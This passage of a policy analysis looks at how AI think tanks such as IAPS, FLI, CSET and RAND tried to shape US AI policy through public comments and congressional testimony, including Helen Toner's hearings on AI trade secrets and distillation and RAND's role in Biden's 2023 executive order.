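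In its comment, IAPS didn't ask for the promotion of AI for cyber defense in critical infrastructure, another item on the list. It did ask for strict standards to protect model weights, which relates to data center security. IAPS said it had "talked a lot about" data center security privately and would soon publish a report. If IAPS influenced this part of the plan, those private conversations may have mattered more than the comment.

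The list also leaves out the requests that failed, which included the H20 restriction, the whistleblower program, REACT, the chip registry, and a proposal to designate AI and advanced computing as a critical infrastructure sector. This is normal for an announcement meant to publicize good news, and IAPS was more candid in its longer response. There, its researchers acknowledged that the plan only called for exploring location verification, suggested that the White House could still create REACT, and listed several gaps for Congress to fill.

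By the end of the year, IAPS had narrowed its claim, saying in its annual review that it had "contributed to" the plan and that its recommendations were "reflected in" the provisions on location verification and research priorities. Apart from national security testing, these are the two areas where the comment and the plan agree most clearly, so the evidence supports "reflected in". "Contributed to" is true if it means that IAPS took part in the consultation, but nobody has published evidence strong enough to show that the plan would have been different without IAPS.

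### Why file a comment that officials will probably reject?

FLI's main requests had little chance with an administration that wanted less regulation of AI companies. Van Beek asked for a moratorium, mandatory off-switches, an eventual ban on AI capable of superhuman persuasion, and tougher antitrust enforcement against big technology companies. The plan contains none of these, and its proposed review of Federal Trade Commission cases goes in nearly the opposite direction on enforcement.

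One explanation is that submitting a comment takes very little effort. *Request for Information for a New US AI Action Plan (OSTP RFI)* (2025), a post on the online forum LessWrong, made this argument to people worried about AI safety, saying that a comment could be worth submitting even though the new administration might not be receptive. It added that safety arguments would have a better chance if they fitted the administration's goal of keeping America ahead.

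FLI seems to have followed a similar strategy. In its comment, it presented the moratorium as a way to "protect the presidency" from losing power to an uncontrollable AI. It proposed a council of religious representatives, led jointly by OSTP and the White House Faith Office, and borrowed language about "engineered social agendas" from Trump's executive order. It also noted that Elon Musk, then working for the administration, had funded FLI's first research grants. Van Beek had spent 20 years advising John Thune, the Republican Senate majority leader. An organization that only wanted to please its supporters would have had little reason to write for this audience.

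But FLI also used the comment to reach its supporters. It made the recommendations the headline of a monthly newsletter, Future of Life Institute's *Recommendations for the AI Action Plan*, which went to more than 44,000 subscribers. The comment also put FLI's position on the public record, where a journalist or congressional aide could later find it in detail. FLI gave a more conventional explanation, describing the comment as proposals for "safeguarding US interests in the age of advanced AI". It did not say how likely it thought the White House was to accept them.

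A count of matches is a poor way to judge such a comment. FLI could have improved its score by asking for more research on AI control, which the plan recommends, instead of a moratorium. That might have made its annual report look better without changing the plan. But the wider benefits of FLI's approach are hard to measure. A newsletter's circulation is an activity count and doesn't show whether any reader changed their mind or any official took the idea of a moratorium more seriously.

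## Testimony before Congress: the cases of CSET and RAND

Because witnesses testify by invitation, a think tank can present testimony as an achievement, and CSET used to report it as a number.

### How CSET counts its testimony

In its annual report for 2023, CSET (2023) listed eight testimonies, more than 300 briefings, and more than 600 "engagements with decision-makers". The last figure seems to include the more than 300 media interviews or quotations that the report also lists, because adding these to the briefings and testimonies gives just over 600. Another total on the same page, 41 new colleagues, is also the sum of smaller items. If so, about half of CSET's engagements with decision-makers were contacts with the press.

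The eight testimonies were probably not all before Congress either. CSET's dated list of highlights includes five congressional hearings, two statements to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (which advises Congress), and an appearance before the National Academies (which advise the government on science). One of the five hearings was called "Illicit IT: Bankrolling Kim Jong Un", so even those five were not all about AI policy.

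The count is still useful to a donor. In 2023, committees in both the Republican-run House and the Democratic-run Senate heard from CSET, which suggests that its reputation wasn't confined to one party.

CSET's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives no totals but names two congressional hearings, one with Helen Toner on AI trade secrets and one with William Hannas on Chinese technology transfer. The fall from five hearings to two doesn't mean that CSET lost influence, because Congress was unusually eager for AI experts in 2023, just after the release of ChatGPT, and the later list may be incomplete.

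CSET instead described its influence in prose, saying, for example, that its study of Chinese defense contracts "informed congressional oversight efforts" on chip exports. This at least connects a piece of research with a decision, but a reader can't check the connection without knowing who used the study and how. Some claims in the 2023 report were easier to verify. For example, anyone can look up the citations to check CSET's statement that a federal AI advisory committee had cited its research heavily. CSET also said that President Biden's order on investment in China "reflected some of the same policies" as a CSET report, without saying that the report had influenced the order.

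### Toner's 2025 testimony on trade secrets

Toner helped found CSET and served on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023. On May 7, 2025, she testified before the House Judiciary subcommittee that handles intellectual property and AI. The chair, California Republican Darrell Issa, opened the hearing by warning that disclosure rules could give American companies' secrets to foreign rivals. Toner replied that Congress could have both security and transparency. She said the secrets that most needed protection were the trained models and the methods of building them, while the public and the government mainly needed other information, such as test results, the goals companies train their models to pursue, and how companies manage risks.

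She made five recommendations, according to the House Judiciary Committee's transcript, *Protecting Our Edge* (2025). Congress should expand voluntary security work between the government and AI companies, make the leading developers more transparent, and invest in technology such as highly secure data centers. It should also consider removing legal obstacles to better security. Her main example was a "safe harbor" from antitrust law, which would assure competing companies that they could legally work together on safety and security. Finally, members should press the companies about their cybersecurity.

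Members asked Toner mostly about other subjects. Hank Johnson, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, asked whether she agreed that competition with China was a reason not to regulate AI, and she explained why she didn't. Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican, asked what action the government needed to take. Toner chose the voluntary security work, and when Massie asked whether it should be compulsory, she said "most likely not". Others asked about transparency, immigration, export controls and Chinese efforts to recruit scientists.

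Nobody asked Toner about antitrust, though Ben Cline, a Virginia Republican, invited the panel to comment on renewing the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which lets companies share information about cyber threats without violating antitrust law. Only the witness he had asked first commented. After the hearing, Issa sent written questions to the four other witnesses, but the published record lists none for Toner.

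Members of Congress later proposed measures similar to several of Toner's recommendations. In July 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced a bill that would require large frontier developers to undergo independent audits and provide transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Toner had suggested disclosure and outside auditors. But neither sponsor belonged to the subcommittee she addressed, and the idea already had many supporters. When Toner later described experts' agreement on transparency, she cited a 2024 article coauthored by Dean Ball, who went on to draft the AI Action Plan.

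The evidence of influence is even weaker for whistleblower protection. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act on May 15, 2025, eight days after Toner recommended such protections. His staff had almost certainly started work on the bill before she spoke.

### The April 2026 hearing

Toner testified again before the full Senate Judiciary Committee on April 22, 2026, this time as CSET's interim executive director. The other two witnesses were an expert on Chinese intellectual property law and the cofounder of a group that helps companies guard against theft. Toner (2026) noted in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* that she had adapted her statement from the one she gave the House. A count of testimonies would include both, although CSET did some of the work only once.

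The new material was about distillation, which means using one AI model's outputs to train another. Companies often do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. Toner was concerned about Chinese companies that had copied capabilities from American models in breach of the terms of service. Anthropic had reported that three Chinese firms used more than 24,000 accounts to distill its models through over 16 million interactions.

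Toner's view had shifted since the House hearing, where she said that DeepSeek, one of those firms, seemed to have followed a fairly standard practice that was a legal gray area. In 2026 she called the evidence of Chinese distillation strong, but told senators that its importance was still unclear and that it would be a mistake to assume China's progress rested solely on theft. She opposed measures against distillation that would detract from other security work.

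One of her seven recommendations was for the Justice Department to clarify that antitrust law allows companies to cooperate against distillation and other threats. At the hearing, she called this the best immediate tool against distillation, according to IPWatchdog's *Broader Concerns Over AI Emerge in Senate Judiciary Hearing* (2026). She also urged Congress to pass the whistleblower bill. Its sponsor, Grassley, chairs the committee, so she was supporting a policy he had already chosen.

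On April 23, a day after Toner testified, the White House alleged that China was stealing American AI technology on an industrial scale (Legis1, 2026). The hearing probably didn't prompt the accusation, since officials are unlikely to have prepared it overnight.

### Where the antitrust bill came from

A more plausible result came three months later, on July 23, when a Republican and a Democrat in each chamber introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act. The bill would let AI companies share information about serious security risks, including distillation by China. They could also agree to delay a dangerous model if they notified the Justice Department first. A company accused of violating antitrust law would have to prove it had acted in good faith and only to address one of the listed risks.

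The bill closely matches the safe harbor that Toner recommended in 2025, and goes further than the guidance she requested in 2026. It also has some connections to her hearings. Issa is a cosponsor, and the House version went to the parent committee of his subcommittee. The Senate version went to the committee that heard Toner in April, as PolicySoup's *S. 5105 (119th)* (2026) records.

But the Law Reform Institute, a group that drafts legislative proposals, is a more likely source of the bill. It developed a proposal on this subject in 2025 and gave the sponsors' offices input on the bill, as its staff disclosed in Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026). They also noted that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had raised antitrust concerns for years, and that the Institute for Law & AI had discussed the need for guidance or a safe harbor in 2024, before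 Toner addressed the House. Bob Latta, one of the bill's House sponsors, had already proposed a similar exemption in June as an amendment to a larger bill.

CSET is not among the bill's endorsers, which include FLI, the Law Reform Institute and a software trade association whose president sat beside Toner at the 2025 hearing, according to *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), from Senator Schiff's office. CSET's absence doesn't count for much, because research centers often avoid endorsing bills, but it leaves only the match and the two hearings as public evidence of CSET's influence.

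Chris Meserole runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. He testified that, because of antitrust concerns, its members had not even discussed how to counter distillation. Toner had made a similar point based on private conversations with people at the companies. Meserole may have had more to tell Congress about the problem, since he could speak for the group where the companies would have had that discussion.

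When the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission asked for public comments on replacing their old guidelines for cooperation between competitors, RAND and at least five other organizations or experts requested antitrust guidance on AI security. As of early August, according to Just Security, the agencies had not issued any. Such guidance would not protect companies from private lawsuits or claims under state law, so the Law Reform Institute also wanted legislation.

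Congress continued to work on distillation in the fall. In October, members of both parties proposed that NIST help companies defend against it (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). In November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China published a joint report on Chinese AI models that recommended sharing more threat information, as Toner had.

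But the two committees also concluded that "much of the PRC's apparent progress" depended on capabilities extracted from American models. Toner had told the Senate that the public evidence didn't show how large a role distillation played. The House committees had received classified briefings, so they may have known more than she did. They had also questioned companies and held closed-door roundtables with officials, industry representatives and academic researchers. Think tanks can contribute to such meetings without giving public testimony.

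### Matheny, RAND and Biden's executive order

Jason Matheny testified before Congress as CSET's first director, then worked on technology and national security in the Biden White House, and became RAND's president in 2022. A count of each think tank's activity would credit his earlier testimony to CSET and his later testimony to RAND, even if the committees mainly wanted to hear from Matheny.

In March 2023, Jason Matheny, RAND's president, warned the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee about AI's risks to national security, including its possible use in developing pathogens and cyber weapons. In testimony that year, he also proposed that the government track the largest AI training runs and that cloud companies check the identity of customers who train large models.

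Biden's executive order on AI, signed on October 30, 2023, had provisions similar to those Matheny had proposed in his testimony. It required developers to notify the government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and to share the results of safety tests. It also told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained powerful models. The similarity alone does not show that Matheny's testimony influenced the order.

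But RAND had a more direct way to influence the order. In December 2023, Brendan Bordelon reported in Politico, drawing partly on a recording of an internal RAND meeting, that RAND staff had helped write it. He also reported that RAND had received more than $15 million that year from Open Philanthropy for work on AI and biosecurity. A RAND spokesperson confirmed that staff had been involved and said RAND's role was to share its research and expertise with policymakers.

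This makes it more likely that RAND influenced the order, but less likely that its testimony did. Staff who could advise the drafters directly didn't need a Senate hearing to reach them. Matheny also knew the White House from his time there. His testimony might still have helped by making the proposals more familiar and respectable, but that effect would be very hard to measure separately because RAND was giving similar advice in public and in private.

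A White House draft from before March 2023 would help because it would show whether officials already planned to require reports on large models. A provision that Matheny recommended to Congress but RAND's staff did not raise with the drafters would also help.

President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it. A new president can quickly undo what a think tank contributed to an executive order.

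### Do members learn from witnesses?

One view is that members of Congress use hearings to learn from experts, and another is that staff choose witnesses who will support a position the committee already holds.

The largest study of congressional witnesses gives some support to both. In *How Are Politicians Informed?*, Ban, Park and You (2023) compiled data on 74,082 committee hearings and 755,540 witnesses from 1960 to 2018. They found that some types of witnesses provided more analytical information than others, so a committee that wants to learn has reason to choose carefully. They also found that partisan considerations affected how much committees relied on outsiders and which ones they invited. Their data cover who testified and what kind of information witnesses offered, but can't show how often testimony changed a bill.

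Members also use hearings to address the public. *When Do Politicians Grandstand?* (2021), by Ju Yeon Park, scored members' statements in 12,820 House hearings held over two decades by how much they aimed to send a political message. Minority-party members did this more when the other party controlled both Congress and the White House. Democrats were in this position at Toner's two hearings, although Republicans also used the hearings to make political points.

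The 2026 hearing, "Stealth Stealing: China's Ongoing Theft of U.S. Innovation", fits the skeptical view fairly well. Grassley's statement for the record called China's threat to intellectual property "alarming, persistent and pervasive" (Grassley, 2026, *Grassley Sounds the Alarm on Chinese Theft of American Intellectual Property*), so he didn't need a witness to persuade him of it. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, asked Toner to repeat an earlier answer about how serious AI companies were about building machines that outperform people, then used it to argue that the companies' goals might be as "nefarious" as those of their foreign counterparts. Toner gave him expert support, but IPWatchdog's account gives no sign that she changed his mind.

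Members had more opportunity to learn at the 2025 hearing. Deborah Ross, a North Carolina Democrat, asked another witness, Benjamin Jensen, whether DeepSeek had succeeded through innovation or theft. He answered, "It's straight-up stealing." Toner asked to respond and said that DeepSeek's engineers had done innovative work but had also apparently used OpenAI's models. Ross thanked her for the addition. Issa had begun the hearing by saying that DeepSeek had clearly taken models from OpenAI, so Toner was challenging his account too. The transcript doesn't show that either member changed their view, but they got better information about the disagreement than a panel of like-minded witnesses would have given them.

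Both views of hearings can be true of the same witness. Committee staff may read a think tank's research months before a hearing, find it persuasive, and invite the researcher to present her conclusions to the members. She would then seem to viewers to be endorsing a settled position, even though her research had helped to shape it.
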